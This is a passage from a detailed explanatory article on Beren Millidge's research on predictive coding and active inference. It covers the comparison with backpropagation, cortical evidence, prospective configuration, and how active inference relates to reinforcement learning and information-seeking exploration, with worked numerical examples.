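# Beren Millidge's research on predictive coding and active inference, and what it implies for AI alignment

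## Predictive coding, active inference and Beren Millidge's research

Predictive coding is the theory that each layer of neurons in the brain predicts the activity of another layer, and that errors in these predictions drive perception and learning. Active inference is a related theory that treats choosing what to do as probabilistic inference, with goals written as observations or states that the agent expects. Beren Millidge worked on both theories as a PhD student and postdoc, then moved to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to.

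Millidge did a PhD in machine learning and computational neuroscience at the University of Edinburgh from 2017 to 2021, and from January 2020 also held a visiting post at the University of Sussex, working with Alexander Tschantz, Christopher Buckley and Anil Seth. From April 2021 to September 2022, Millidge was a postdoc at Oxford with the neuroscientist Rafal Bogacz. Millidge then led research at Conjecture, a London alignment company, until May 2023, and spent two months as one of four co-founders of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Millidge's CV lists a post since July 2023 as co-founder and chief scientist of Zyphra, a company that trains language models. AMD, whose hardware Zyphra uses, gives the same title.

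### Credit assignment and backpropagation

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by the weights, adds them up and passes on the result, often after applying a fixed nonlinear function. Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs are correct. When an output is wrong, training requires working out how much each connection contributed to the error. This is the credit assignment problem, and it is hard because most weights in a deep network are many layers away from the output.

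This problem arises even in a very small network. Suppose an input of 1 is multiplied by a weight of 2 to give a middle unit the value 2, which is then multiplied by a weight of 3 to give an output of 6, when the right answer was 7. The second weight acts on the output directly, but the first acts on it only through the second. Raising the first weight from 2 to 2.1 raises the output by 0.3 because the second weight triples the 0.1 increase in the middle unit.

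Backpropagation, or backprop, is the standard solution. It runs the network forwards, measures the error at the output, and uses the chain rule of calculus to work back layer by layer. For each weight it computes a gradient, the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes. Training then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

The brain has to assign credit too, since many layers of neurons separate the senses from the cells that learn abstract things. In *Thoughts on future of PC*, Millidge (2023) calls this perhaps the most fundamental challenge of neuroscience at the computational level, and gives it as a main motive for the research. Neuroscientists usually give two reasons for doubting that the brain runs backprop. The first is that backprop is not local. A synapse has access to little more than the activity of the two neurons it joins, but the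 correct change to the first weight above depends on the second weight and on an error at the far end of the network. The second is that backprop sends errors back through the same weights that carried the signal forwards. Axons carry signals in only one direction, so the brain would need a second set of connections with exactly matching strengths, and it is unclear what could keep the two sets equal as both change during learning.

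### How predictive coding works

Predictive coding has roots in work on the retina from the early 1980s, but its first well-known success came in 1999, when Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard simulated a small predictive coding network for vision. Some neurons in visual cortex fire at a bar that ends just outside the patch of the visual field they respond to, and fire less if the bar extends further. A pure feature detector should not be able to do this, because it has no information from outside its patch. In Rao and Ballard's network, the higher layer predicts that the bar continues, and the unit fires when that prediction is wrong. Karl Friston later gave the model a statistical foundation. *Predictive Coding* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021), a long review of the theory and its evidence, sets out the derivation.

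It starts from a generative model, a probabilistic account of how hidden causes x produce observations o. Perception has to run the other way, from an observation to its probable causes. Bayes' rule gives the exact answer, p(x|o), but computing it means summing over every possible cause, which is usually out of reach. Variational inference swaps the sum for an optimisation. It picks a simple distribution q(x) and adjusts it to lower a quantity called the variational free energy:

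F = KL[q(x) ‖ p(x|o)] − ln p(o)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. The second term does not depend on q, so adjusting q to lower F brings q closer to p(x|o). F also equals the average of ln q(x) − ln p(o, x) under q, which can be calculated without knowing the intractable p(x|o).

Predictive coding follows from two further assumptions. Each layer's activity has a Gaussian distribution centred on the prediction it receives from the layer above, and q puts all its weight on a single best guess. The logarithm of a Gaussian is, up to a constant, minus half the squared distance from its centre divided by the variance. With the variances fixed, the free energy therefore reduces to a sum of squared prediction errors:

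F = ½ Σ (activity − prediction)² / variance

The inverse of the variance, which the literature calls precision, sets how much each error counts. With every variance at 1, it drops out.

The network lowers F by changing its activities quickly and its weights slowly. The activities change first, with the weights fixed. Each unit's activity moves towards a compromise between the value predicted for it and the value that would make its own prediction of the next layer correct. Once the activities have settled, each weight changes by a small step, proportional to the prediction error at one end of the connection multiplied by the activity at the other. The review identifies the fast process with perception and changing firing rates, and the slow one with learning and changing synapses.

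The small network from before shows both stages. Hold the input at 1 and the output at the correct value, 7, and let the middle unit, v1, move freely. Its predicted value is 2, and it predicts 3·v1 for the output, so the network minimises

F = ½(v1 − 2)² + ½(7 − 3·v1)²

The slope of F is 10·v1 − 23, which is zero at v1 = 2.3.

| | Before settling | After settling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Middle unit | 2 | 2.3 |
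| Error at the middle unit | 0 | 0.3 |
| Error at the output | 1 | 0.1 |
| F | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The middle unit settles at 2.3, where its own error pulls it down with strength 0.3 and the output error pulls it up with equal strength, 3 × 0.1. The first weight then changes in proportion to 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and the second in proportion to 0.1 × 2.3 = 0.23. A step one tenth that size gives weights of 2.03 and 3.023, and a new forward pass gives about 6.14 instead of 6. At the start the whole error was at the output, so a local rule could not have changed the first weight. Settling moved part of the error to the middle unit, which let the rule change that weight too. Backprop would change the weights by different amounts, but Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley showed in 2020 that a modified version of the procedure computes backprop's gradients.

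Predictive coding answers the first objection to backprop better than the second, because the factor of 3 in the upward pull is the forward weight used backwards. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge this and name two more implausible features. Units need the derivative of their own response function, and each needs an error unit wired to it one-to-one. They report that earlier experiments by Millidge, Tschantz, Seth and Buckley relaxed all three requirements. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, separate backward weights that started random and learned by their own local rule did as well as exact copies. Dropping the derivatives did little harm, and learned connections could replace the one-to-one wiring. MNIST is an easy test, so these results show that exact symmetry is unnecessary in principle, but not whether networks can do without it on harder problems.

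The example also reverses the usual direction of prediction. As a theory of the brain, predictive coding puts sensory data at the bottom and causes at the top, so predictions flow from causes to data. Here the input is at the top and the answer is at the bottom, an arrangement the review calls discriminative. On MNIST, networks in this arrangement often classify digits about as accurately as backprop-trained ones, but tend to draw blurry digits when run in reverse. Networks in the brain-like arrangement draw good digits but classify less well. The comparison with backprop concerns the discriminative arrangement, which is one reason to be careful about applying the comparison to the cortex.

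### Active inference and the free energy principle

Active inference, proposed by Friston, applies similar mathematics to action. According to Millidge's *A Retrospective on Active Inference* (2024), its two core claims are that decisions can usefully be understood as inference problems and that adaptive action follows from the free energy principle. Roughly, the principle is that anything that exists as a distinct entity must perform approximate Bayesian inference, including over its own actions. An active inference agent has a generative model that treats the outcomes it aims for as probable. It ranks plans by their expected free energy, a score that combines progress towards those outcomes with information gained.

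Predictive coding does not depend on the free energy principle. People often conflate the two because Friston helped develop both, but the derivation above uses only a Gaussian model and a standard approximation from statistics. Millidge likewise argued in 2023 that predictive coding makes sense on ordinary Bayesian grounds whether or not the principle is true. The distinction matters for testing. In *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology and cites Millidge and Friston as proponents who agree. He accepts, however, that a hypothesis about the cortex can be a substantive claim that is either true or false, and Millidge writes that predictive coding is "entirely falsifiable".

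### The evidence from the cortex

To test the theory, neuroscientists need to know where in the cortex to look for predictions and errors. The leading proposal in the 2021 review is a circuit that André Bastos and colleagues described in 2012. In their proposal, each cortical area, such as the first visual area V1, acts as one layer of a predictive coding network. Cells near the surface hold the area's current estimate and its errors, and send the errors up to the next area. Deep cells turn the estimate into predictions and send them down. This fits the known wiring fairly well, since surface cells project forwards, deep cells project back, and connections between areas nearly always run both ways.

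Millidge and colleagues acknowledge several mismatches between the predictive coding model and the cortex. The model has no role for a strong pathway from the deep cells of one area to the deep cells of the area below. Subtracting a prediction requires inhibition, but long-range feedback in the cortex is mostly excitatory. Neurons also cannot fire at a negative rate, so representing both positive and negative errors requires either a high, wasteful baseline firing rate or two separate populations with very precise wiring.

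The review's introduction describes the circuit models as "increasingly supported by neurobiological evidence", but its detailed discussion is more guarded and is the better guide. Neurons respond less to expected stimuli, but adaptation, the fading of a response to anything repeated, explains much of that equally well. Brain imaging gives mixed results, and the theory makes no clear prediction for a whole region because errors may fall while the activity of neighbouring cells rises. Some studies report distinct populations that look like prediction and error neurons. However, certain versions of the theory store the error in a separate compartment of the same cell, so failing to find error neurons would not refute the theory. The review concludes that experiments had so far struggled either to confirm or to refute it. Millidge took a similar but somewhat more favourable view in 2023, when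 he called the direct evidence only "vaguely supportive" but still better than the evidence for any rival global theory of the brain.

Since then, the case for the classic circuit has become harder to make. In *Predictive coding*, Gabhart, Xiong and Bastos (2025) reviewed experiments designed to separate prediction from adaptation. An animal or person repeatedly hears a sequence of tones such as AAAB. The B differs from the tones before it (a local oddball), so a response to it could come from neurons that haven't adapted. Then they hear AAAA. Adaptation should weaken the response to the last A because it is a repetition, but that A also breaks the learned pattern (a global oddball), so a strong response would point to a real prediction error.

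Imaging and other measures that pool the activity of many neurons show responses to global oddballs across much of the cortex, including sensory areas, but recordings of individual neurons firing in monkeys mostly do not. Neurons in a mid-level auditory area responded to local oddballs but not to global ones, and neurons in the visual areas V1 and V4 responded equally to predictable and unpredictable images once the researchers allowed for adaptation. Signs of global oddballs appeared in prefrontal cortex, far from the sensory areas, but only about 2% of neurons there responded individually in one study and 9% in another. In one prefrontal area the signal vanished under anaesthesia, whereas responses to local oddballs persist in unconscious animals.

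This is serious evidence against error signals that start in early sensory cortex and feed forward, and it is somewhat more persuasive because Bastos led the 2012 circuit proposal. However, Gabhart and colleagues are promoting an alternative, which they call predictive routing. In their account, slow brain rhythms damp the pathways for expected input, and an "error" is just the response of unprepared cortex. They argue that neither the recording method nor the choice of cells explains the missing signals.

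Other recent findings are mixed. A 2025 study in rats, *Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions*, reports neurons that react when an expected sound fails to arrive. Adaptation can't easily explain this, since there is no new sound to respond to. In people, imaging work described in *Feature-specific predictive processing* found that every visual area, including V1, responded more to images with surprising high-level content, but not to low-level surprise. The classic theory instead has each area compute errors in its own kind of feature, such as edges in V1 and objects in higher areas. Feedback from higher areas would explain the imaging results better than locally computed errors. In *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing*, a review by several dozen researchers, Aizenbud, Audette and colleagues still consider it an open question which layers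 and cells compute predictions and errors.

Computer models offer another kind of indirect evidence. In *Local learning is all you need*, Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) trained networks on video so that each level learned to predict its own future input and no learning signal crossed between levels. They compared the networks' internal activity with brain scans of people looking at 515 photographs. Their main model matched the scans significantly better than two standard vision networks in 7 of 14 comparisons and never significantly worse, so learning by local prediction can produce brain-like representations. But when they explicitly subtracted the prediction from the input, which brought the design closer to Rao and Ballard's, the fit in higher visual areas dropped sharply and the standard networks did better in 21 of 28 comparisons.

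## Is predictive coding the same algorithm as backpropagation?

Predictive coding and backprop can compute identical weight changes, but the known proof of an exact match requires the network to keep its predictions fixed at their original values while its activities settle. Ordinary predictive coding, the version neuroscientists look for in the cortex, lets the predictions change, so its weight changes generally differ from backprop's. Much of the disagreement over the 2020 result is about how much this condition matters.

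### How predictive coding reproduces the chain rule

Whittington and Bogacz (2017) trained a layered predictive coding network with local rules and showed that its weight changes converge to backprop's for certain parameter values. In 2020, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley extended this result from simple stacks of layers to any computation graph. A computation graph is a diagram of a calculation in which each node is an intermediate value and each arrow runs from one value to another that is computed from it. It can describe networks that branch, rejoin or multiply signals.

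Each node i has a value v_i and a prediction v̂_i, which the network computes from the nodes that feed into it. The prediction error is ε_i = v_i − v̂_i, and with every variance at 1 the free energy is half the sum of the squared errors. Changing v_i affects the node's own error and also the errors of its children, the nodes it feeds into. Moving downhill on the free energy therefore gives

dv_i/dt = −ε_i + Σ_j ε_j ∂v̂_j/∂v_i

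where the sum runs over the children. (The preprint prints this equation with a sign error.) The first term pulls the node back towards its prediction, and the second pushes it towards a value that would reduce its children's errors. The node stops moving when the two balance:

ε_i = Σ_j ε_j ∂v̂_j/∂v_i

This has the same form as the chain rule that backprop uses. If L is the loss, the measure of error at the output, then

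∂L/∂v_i = Σ_j (∂L/∂v_j)(∂v̂_j/∂v_i)

If the loss is half the squared error, the prediction error at the output is the correct answer minus the network's answer, which is the gradient of the loss with its sign flipped. Apart from the sign, predictive coding and backpropagation start from the same value and work backward by the same rule, so they agree at every node. The flipped sign makes the weights move in the direction that lowers the loss.

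Backprop evaluates the output error and all the derivatives at the values from the forward pass, but in ordinary predictive coding the nodes' values change as the network settles, and so do the predictions computed from them. Millidge and colleagues therefore held every prediction at its forward-pass value. This is called the fixed-prediction assumption.

The small network from the background section shows the effect. Its input is 1, its weights are 2 and 3, and the correct output is 7. With the predictions fixed at 2 and 6, the output error stays at 1. That error pushes the middle unit up with strength 3 × 1 = 3, so the unit moves until its own error is also 3. The first weight then changes in proportion to 3 × 1 = 3 and the second in proportion to 1 × 2 = 2.

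| | Backprop | Predictive coding, fixed predictions | Ordinary predictive coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error signal at the output | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Error signal at the middle unit | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Change to first weight | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Change to second weight | 2 | 2 | 0.23 |

The overall size of the changes matters little, because a learning rate can rescale it. Their ratio matters more, and it is 1.5 for backprop and about 1.3 for ordinary predictive coding. In the middle column, the middle unit has settled at 5, but the second weight's change uses the unit's forward-pass value of 2. A synapse that used the unit's current activity would change by 5 instead, so the network has to store the old value.

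### The experiments

Millidge and colleagues first tested the method on a small mathematical function with a branching graph, where the prediction errors converged to the exact gradients. They then trained image networks on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 categories), using five random seeds. They also trained a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads a sequence one item at a time, using the same weights at each step, and an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that multiply signals together. All of these networks performed nearly identically to those trained with backprop.

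The derivation already implies this result if the network settles fully. The experiments show that settling works in practice, in about 100–200 steps, including on the LSTM's complex graph. This required roughly 100 times as much computation as backprop. Millidge later described that figure as an upper bound, needed only to match the gradients to several decimal places, and estimated that good tuning could reduce it to around 10 times.

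### The 2021 debate

The paper reached a wider audience in 2021, when the LessWrong user lsusr wrote that it "permanently fuses artificial intelligence and neuroscience into a single mathematical field". In lsusr's view, predictive coding and backprop are two hardware implementations of one algorithm, and the result opens up possibilities for neuromorphic hardware (chips modelled on the brain). Scott Alexander linked to the post on the blog Astral Codex Ten in *[LINK] Unifying Predictive Coding With Backpropagation*, but was less excited. Alexander claimed no knowledge of the mathematics and thought the two fields remained very different in practice, but saw the research as some evidence that artificial and natural intelligence are more alike than people had thought.

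Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, drew a more specific conclusion in the LessWrong comments. Neural networks seemed to need far more data than people to reach the same skill at a game such as StarCraft. This might be because brains are bigger, start with useful instincts or a special architecture, benefit from years of childhood learning, or have a better learning algorithm than backprop. Kokotajlo argued that the paper, if right, rules out the last explanation, because brains use predictive coding, which is basically backprop, so they can't be using something dramatically better. This matters for forecasting because, if the learning rule isn't the difference, a large enough network trained with backprop might learn as efficiently as a person.

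Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected to several parts of this:

- **The result is less surprising than it looks.** Researchers already knew that Bayesian networks, which represent probabilistic dependencies as a graph, can compute gradients from local information. Showing that a Gaussian version approximates backprop is little evidence that the brain uses that version.
- **The brain may use something else.** Many algorithms resemble predictive coding without being equivalent to backprop. Demski was also sceptical that neuroscience had pinned down what the brain does.
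- **The data gap points the other way.** Some algorithms, such as genetic programming, learn from less data than neural networks at the cost of more computation. If people learn from less data than backprop needs, the natural inference is that they use a better algorithm.

Kokotajlo replied that a brain could run something like backprop at a low level and still learn quickly, because the networks it trains might implement better learning methods. Demski answered that if the low-level process is slow, it will be slow to discover those methods. Kokotajlo wanted to start by working out the brain's low-level algorithm, then infer from it whether a brain-sized artificial network could learn as efficiently as a person. Demski thought it more natural to start with artificial networks, which are easier to study than the brain. Researchers could measure how the amount of data a network needs grows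 with its size, then check whether the brain plausibly fits the same pattern.

I think Demski made the stronger argument, but the biggest problem with Kokotajlo's inference is that it uses "predictive coding" in two senses. The limited evidence from brains concerns ordinary predictive coding, while the 2020 equivalence applies to a modified version with fixed predictions.

 Showing that brains do the first would not show that they do the second.

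Millidge was more cautious than either lsusr or Kokotajlo in an Astral Codex Ten comment that a LessWrong reader later quoted in the thread. Millidge pointed out that predictive coding has its own biological problems, including matching weights and one-to-one error units, and that there was not much evidence for error neurons in the brain. Millidge added that even a brain capable of backprop need not learn by simple gradient descent, and might use backprop as one part of a more powerful algorithm. When a reader asked about the debate a couple of years later, Demski cited this comment to support the view that nobody yet knew which algorithm the brain runs.

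### The case against

Rosenbaum (2021), in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, examined predictive coding with and without the fixed-prediction assumption. Without it, as in ordinary predictive coding, the weight updates differ from backprop's gradients because each settled value differs from the prediction for it. The two would match exactly only if every value equaled its prediction, but then every error would be zero and the weights would have stopped changing.

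In Rosenbaum's experiments, a five-layer network trained on MNIST with ordinary predictive coding was about as accurate as one trained with backprop, although its weight changes did not match the true gradients. Training took 31 seconds, compared with 8 for backprop. With small settling steps and more than 100 iterations, the weight changes came close to the gradients in the last two layers but differed substantially in the first two, where credit assignment is hardest. When a six-layer network was trained on CIFAR-10, the loss kept growing and training failed. A network can therefore learn an easy task without backprop's gradients, but this is little evidence that it can learn harder ones that way.

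Rosenbaum concluded that, with the assumption, predictive coding is "algorithmically equivalent" to a direct implementation of backprop, which makes it doubtful that predictive coding is any more biologically plausible. The equivalence follows from the settling equation. If a node takes a full step of size 1, its old error cancels and its new error is exactly the sum of its children's errors times the derivatives. In the small network, one such step takes the middle unit from 2 to 5. Taking these steps layer by layer from the output is backprop's backward pass, and the 100–200 smaller steps reach the same numbers more slowly.

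The assumption also removes much of what made predictive coding interesting as a theory of the brain. Rosenbaum showed that under this assumption, the precisions of the hidden layers, which are supposed to set how much each error counts, have no effect on learning. A large error also doesn't necessarily mark a surprising feature of the input. The middle unit's error of 3, for example, measures how strongly that unit affects a mistake at the output.

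The need for matching weights and one-to-one error units also remains. Millidge said in the Astral Codex Ten comment that it was unclear whether the remedies tried so far would scale to larger networks.

Zahid, Guo and Fountas added a computational objection in a 2023 critical evaluation. They derived bounds on the running time of several predictive coding variants and found that none improves on backprop's. Although predictive coding can update every layer at once, information about the output error still needs at least one step per layer to reach the first weights. Supporters had hoped that simultaneous updates would make it faster than backprop, which has to finish one layer before starting the next.

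By March 2023, Millidge agreed with most of this, writing that the assumptions needed to approximate backprop well turn predictive coding into "essentially a bad version of backprop", with the same restrictions and biological problems. Millidge called this approach and related algorithms, such as equilibrium propagation, largely a dead end, and thought the field had made almost no progress on how the brain assigns credit. Millidge also didn't expect predictive coding to compete with backprop on GPUs, the chips used for most AI training, because GPUs have to simulate the network's settling.

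Millidge criticised predictive coding as a way to imitate backprop but remained positive about other parts of the theory. A predictive coding network can run in reverse, fill in missing inputs or recall a stored pattern from a noisy one, because it models how all its values depend on each other. Millidge also saw promise in learning from one example at a time, and in analogue hardware where the network would settle physically, much as connected springs come to rest.

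### What happens without the assumption

Millidge instead favoured letting the predictions move and accepting that the result differs from backprop. Millidge, Bogacz and other researchers call the underlying principle prospective configuration. The neurons first settle into the activity they should have after learning, and the weights then change to make that activity more likely next time.

Their example is a bear that has learned to expect the sound of water and the smell of salmon when it sees a river. One day it smells the salmon but, perhaps because of an ear injury, hears nothing. It should lower its expectation of the sound without lowering its expectation of the smell.

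A toy version shows why the two algorithms behave differently. Suppose the sight of the river has the value 1 and feeds a middle unit that predicts both the sound and the smell. Every weight is 1, so the network predicts 1 for both, but the correct values are now 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell. Backprop lowers the weight into the middle unit, so for a small learning step the smell prediction falls half as much as the sound prediction, even though it was already correct. In predictive coding, the middle unit first settles at 2/3. This makes the smell prediction too low, so the network strengthens the smell connection, which partly offsets the lower weight into the middle unit. The smell prediction then falls only one-seventh as much as the sound prediction.

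The researchers report that prospective configuration learns more efficiently than backprop in several situations that animals face, including online learning, and that it reproduces data from human and animal learning experiments. Millidge and colleagues also proved that it converges to the same minima of the loss as backprop, so the two algorithms can reach the same solutions in different ways. These results support Millidge's advice to stop imitating backprop. They don't yet show a practical advantage, since Millidge saw none when networks process large batches of examples before each weight change, which is how most large models train. *Predictive Coding Networks and Inference Learning* (van Zwol, Jefferson and van den Broek, 2024) also says that training predictive coding networks has historically taken more computation than backprop, though later improvements have reduced the amount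 needed.

As Innocenti explains in *Can We Scale Predictive Coding?*, a 2026 analysis found that predictive coding's gradients converge to backprop's when a network is much wider than it is deep, provided its weights are scaled to keep training stable. This happens without holding the predictions fixed.

The small network suggests why. If we replace its one middle unit with 1,000 units, each with the value 2 and a weight of 3/1,000 to the output, the output is still 6, but the output error pulls only weakly on each unit. After settling, each unit is at about 2.003 instead of 2.3, and the output error is about 0.99 instead of 0.1. The predictions have barely moved, so the network nearly meets the fixed-prediction assumption on its own. This depends on the scaling. With weights of 3/√1,000, the combined pull would be as strong as before, and the output error would again shrink to a tenth of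 its starting value.

Innocenti's theory covers only linear networks, but in experiments the gradients also converged for nonlinear ones, including image networks and transformers (the architecture behind most language models), on datasets as large as ImageNet. Innocenti suggests that the brain may also be wide enough relative to its depth, with around 10,000 synapses per neuron and six cortical layers. The six layers are a questionable measure of depth, because they are sheets of cells within each area, and the standard predictive coding circuit treats a whole area as one layer. Even so, a chain of several dozen areas would have far fewer layers than a neuron has synapses.

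This weakens one part of Millidge's conclusion, because a network can approximate backprop using ordinary settling, without the most artificial assumption in the 2020 paper. The network still needs matching backward weights, and it still has to do the computation for settling, which Innocenti calls the main bottleneck. If predictive coding computes nearly the same weight changes as backprop in wide networks, the advantages of prospective configuration over backprop should also shrink there. Innocenti leaves open whether other ways of scaling the weights would preserve a difference, perhaps a useful one.

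### What could settle the question

The oddball experiments described earlier can't settle the question, because they test for responses to surprise, and an error signal that assigns credit need not track surprise. Failing to find separate error neurons wouldn't settle it either, because in a rival account, set out in the textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, the same neurons carry the error as a change in their activity over time.

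A better test would use a brain–computer interface, in which researchers decide how much each recorded neuron moves a cursor. They would then know how much each neuron contributed to a mistake, and could check whether the neuron receives a teaching signal of the right sign and size. To separate prospective configuration from backprop, they could record the same neurons before feedback, during it and after learning. Prospective configuration predicts that a neuron's activity during feedback shifts towards what it will be after learning. In a very wide network this shift could be too small to detect, so a second test could look at behaviour like the bear's. If learning that one expectation was wrong damages a correct one as much as backprop predicts, that would weaken the case for prospective configuration.

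For AI, the test is to train a large predictive coding network with ordinary settling and separately learned backward weights, on a task such as language modelling, and compare its performance and total compute with backprop's. Innocenti estimates that fast enough settling could speed up training by a factor of roughly the network's depth, because all the layers could update their weights in parallel. Innocenti expects predictive coding to need analogue hardware to beat backprop, but it is not yet known whether it can run on such hardware.

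## Is active inference different from reinforcement learning?

Active inference and reinforcement learning (RL) are closely related mathematically. RL trains an agent to choose actions that earn more reward, and an active inference agent can treat the same reward as an outcome it expects. The main difference is that active inference also values information for its own sake. Millidge and colleagues found that this extra value does not follow from minimising free energy, although proponents had argued that it does. RL researchers can get the same effect by giving the agent a bonus for gaining information.

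### The case for a single objective

In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022) argue that an intelligent system optimises only one thing, the evidence for its model of the world. Perception changes beliefs to fit the data, learning changes the model's parameters, and action changes the data. For example, a cold agent whose model treats warmth as normal can make the model right by moving somewhere warm. In their account, RL is a special case in which the agent has a very precise preference for one outcome, called reward, and only vague preferences about everything else. Millidge is a co-author, although he had already published much of the criticism below.

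The second part of the case concerns curiosity. An agent that always takes the best action it knows may never discover a better one, so RL researchers often add a bonus for exploring. Proponents of active inference say that their agents need no such addition, because curiosity is already part of the expected free energy. For a plan π, this is

G(π) = E[ln q(x|π) − ln p̃(o, x)]

where the average is over what the agent expects to happen under the plan. Here q(x|π) is the agent's belief about the hidden state x before it makes an observation o, and p̃ is a model biased towards the outcomes it prefers. The usual choice is p̃(o, x) = p̃(o) q(x|o), which combines the preferred distribution of observations with the agent's belief after observing. Substituting this gives

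G(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[KL(q(x|o) ‖ q(x|π))]

The first term is low when the plan makes preferred observations likely. The second subtracts the expected information gain, which is how far the agent expects the observation to shift its beliefs. The agent favours plans with low G, so it seeks both preferred observations and information.

Suppose food is behind one of two doors, each equally likely. Reading a sign that names the right door would make the agent certain where the food is, an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69, while reading a blank sign would give it no information. If the agent has no preference between the signs themselves, G is 0.69 lower for the informative one. An RL agent that plans two steps ahead would also read the informative sign, because doing so raises its chance of getting food from 1/2 to 1, but the active inference agent would read it even if it could never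 open either door.

### How deep active inference agents performed

Early active inference agents scored every possible plan using tables that researchers usually filled in by hand, so the agents could only handle toy problems. *Deep Active Inference as Variational Policy Gradients* (Millidge, 2019) replaced the tables with neural networks. One network predicted the next state, another chose actions, and a third estimated each action's expected free energy by combining the value for the current step with its own estimate for later steps. Many RL agents learn the value of an action in a similar way. Millidge also set ln p̃(o) equal to the task's reward, up to a constant, so the agent had the same goal as an RL agent.

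The three test tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-jointed pendulum and landing a simulated spacecraft. Millidge compared the agent with basic versions of two standard RL methods, Q-learning and actor-critic, using small networks with 100 hidden units and the same settings throughout. The three methods performed comparably. The agents could see the full state in every task, so the experiments didn't test how well active inference handles hidden information.

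In *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020), Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues tested exploration more directly. Their agent learned a model of its environment and used it to plan.

| Task | Reward | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain Car | Only at the goal | The same agent without information gain, and one that sought uncertain transitions | Solved within a single trial |
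| Cup Catch | Only at the goal | The same two agents | About equal |
| Half Cheetah, running and flipping | Frequent | Soft actor-critic, an RL method that favours varied actions | Learned from considerably less experience |
| Ant Maze | None | Random actions | Covered substantially more of the maze in 35 episodes |

The Half Cheetah result looks like the strongest, since the agent trained for about 100 episodes and the researchers plotted soft actor-critic's score after 2,000 for reference. But soft actor-critic doesn't plan with a learned model, and planning alone can greatly reduce how much experience an agent needs. Mountain Car and Cup Catch better isolate the effect of the information term, which helped in Mountain Car but not in Cup Catch. The researchers suggest that random actions were enough to find the goal in Cup Catch.

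These experiments showed that active inference could work with modern neural networks, but not that it beat RL more generally. Later in 2020, Imohiosen, Watson and Peters wrote in *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* that the framework had yet to produce competitive algorithms for practical sensorimotor control.

### Where each theory puts the reward

RL can also treat choosing actions as inference, an approach called control as inference. It adds a variable to the model that records whether an action was optimal, and sets the log-probability that the action was optimal equal to the reward. The agent then infers which actions it would take if it were acting optimally.

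*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) examines how the two theories differ. Some differences are easy to remove. In active inference, the agent usually picks a fixed sequence of actions, whereas in control as inference it learns a rule for acting in each state, but either theory can use either approach, and both can handle hidden states. The theories still differ in how they encode reward. Control as inference leaves the agent's model of the world unbiased and puts the reward in the extra variable, while active inference builds the reward into the model's predictions.

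This affects how the agents explore. Control as inference encourages varied actions, so its agent might try doors at random, while an active inference agent would look for the sign. When the researchers replaced the preferences p̃(o) with p̃(o|x), the probability of an observation given the state, the information-seeking term disappeared, leaving the standard form of control as inference for an agent that can see the full state.

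Building goals into the model also creates a problem. An agent that expects to find food because it wants food still needs accurate beliefs about where the food is. Earlier in 2020, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley had proposed avoiding this by keeping two models, one of what is likely to happen and one of what the agent wants.

### Does curiosity follow from free energy?

Proponents derive expected free energy (G) roughly as follows. The free energy principle requires an agent to minimise free energy, so the only consistent belief it can have about its own plans is that they will minimise free energy in the future. Because it doesn't know its future observations, it has to average over them. They conclude that the agent will minimise G.

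Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, argue that the last step fails, because G isn't the free energy of the future. The free energy that perception minimises is

F = E[ln q(x|o) − ln p(o, x)]

To extend this to a plan, they keep the same terms, average over future observations and use the biased model:

F_future(π) = E[ln q(x|o) − ln p̃(o, x)]

The formula for G has q(x|π) in place of q(x|o), so it uses the belief before the observation instead of the belief after it. Subtracting one from the other gives

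F_future(π) − G(π) = E[ln q(x|o) − ln q(x|π)] = expected information gain

Expected free energy is the free energy of the future minus the information gain. An agent's curiosity comes from minimizing expected free energy instead of the free energy of the future, and the free energy principle does not justify that substitution.

Millidge and colleagues go further and say that F_future discourages exploration. This is true if the preferences are in p̃(o|x). If they are in p̃(o), as in the formula for G above, q(x|o) cancels out and only the goal term is left. F_future then neither encourages nor discourages exploration, and an agent minimising it would be indifferent between the two signs.

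G also lacks a property that made free energy useful. Free energy is an upper bound on surprise, −ln p(o), so minimising it limits how high surprise can be. But when the agent's inference is accurate, G is a lower bound on expected surprise, so expected surprise can be high even when G is low.

Some later work supports the criticism. In a thesis at TU Darmstadt, Schneider also doubts that active inference explains curiosity, although its information-seeking helped agents explore difficult environments with sparse rewards. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried to derive the four common formulas for expected free energy from a single definition. In one setting they recovered all four, but according to the 2024 preprint, nobody had justified the definition there, and it restricts which preferences an agent can have. In the other setting, a justification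 exists but covers only two of the formulas, neither of which is the split into goal-seeking and information gain.

### Evidence and divergence objectives

*Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) finds another source of curiosity in how an agent treats its desired distribution of outcomes, p. Let q be the distribution of outcomes that its actions produce. An evidence objective maximises E_q[ln p], which makes the preferred outcomes as likely as possible. If ln p is the reward plus a constant, this is ordinary reward maximisation. A divergence objective minimises KL(q‖p), which makes q match p.

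Suppose there are two possible outcomes, with desired probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the agent can choose any probabilities it likes.

| Probability of first outcome | E_q[ln p] | Entropy of q | KL(q‖p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | −0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.78 | 0.69 | 0.09 |

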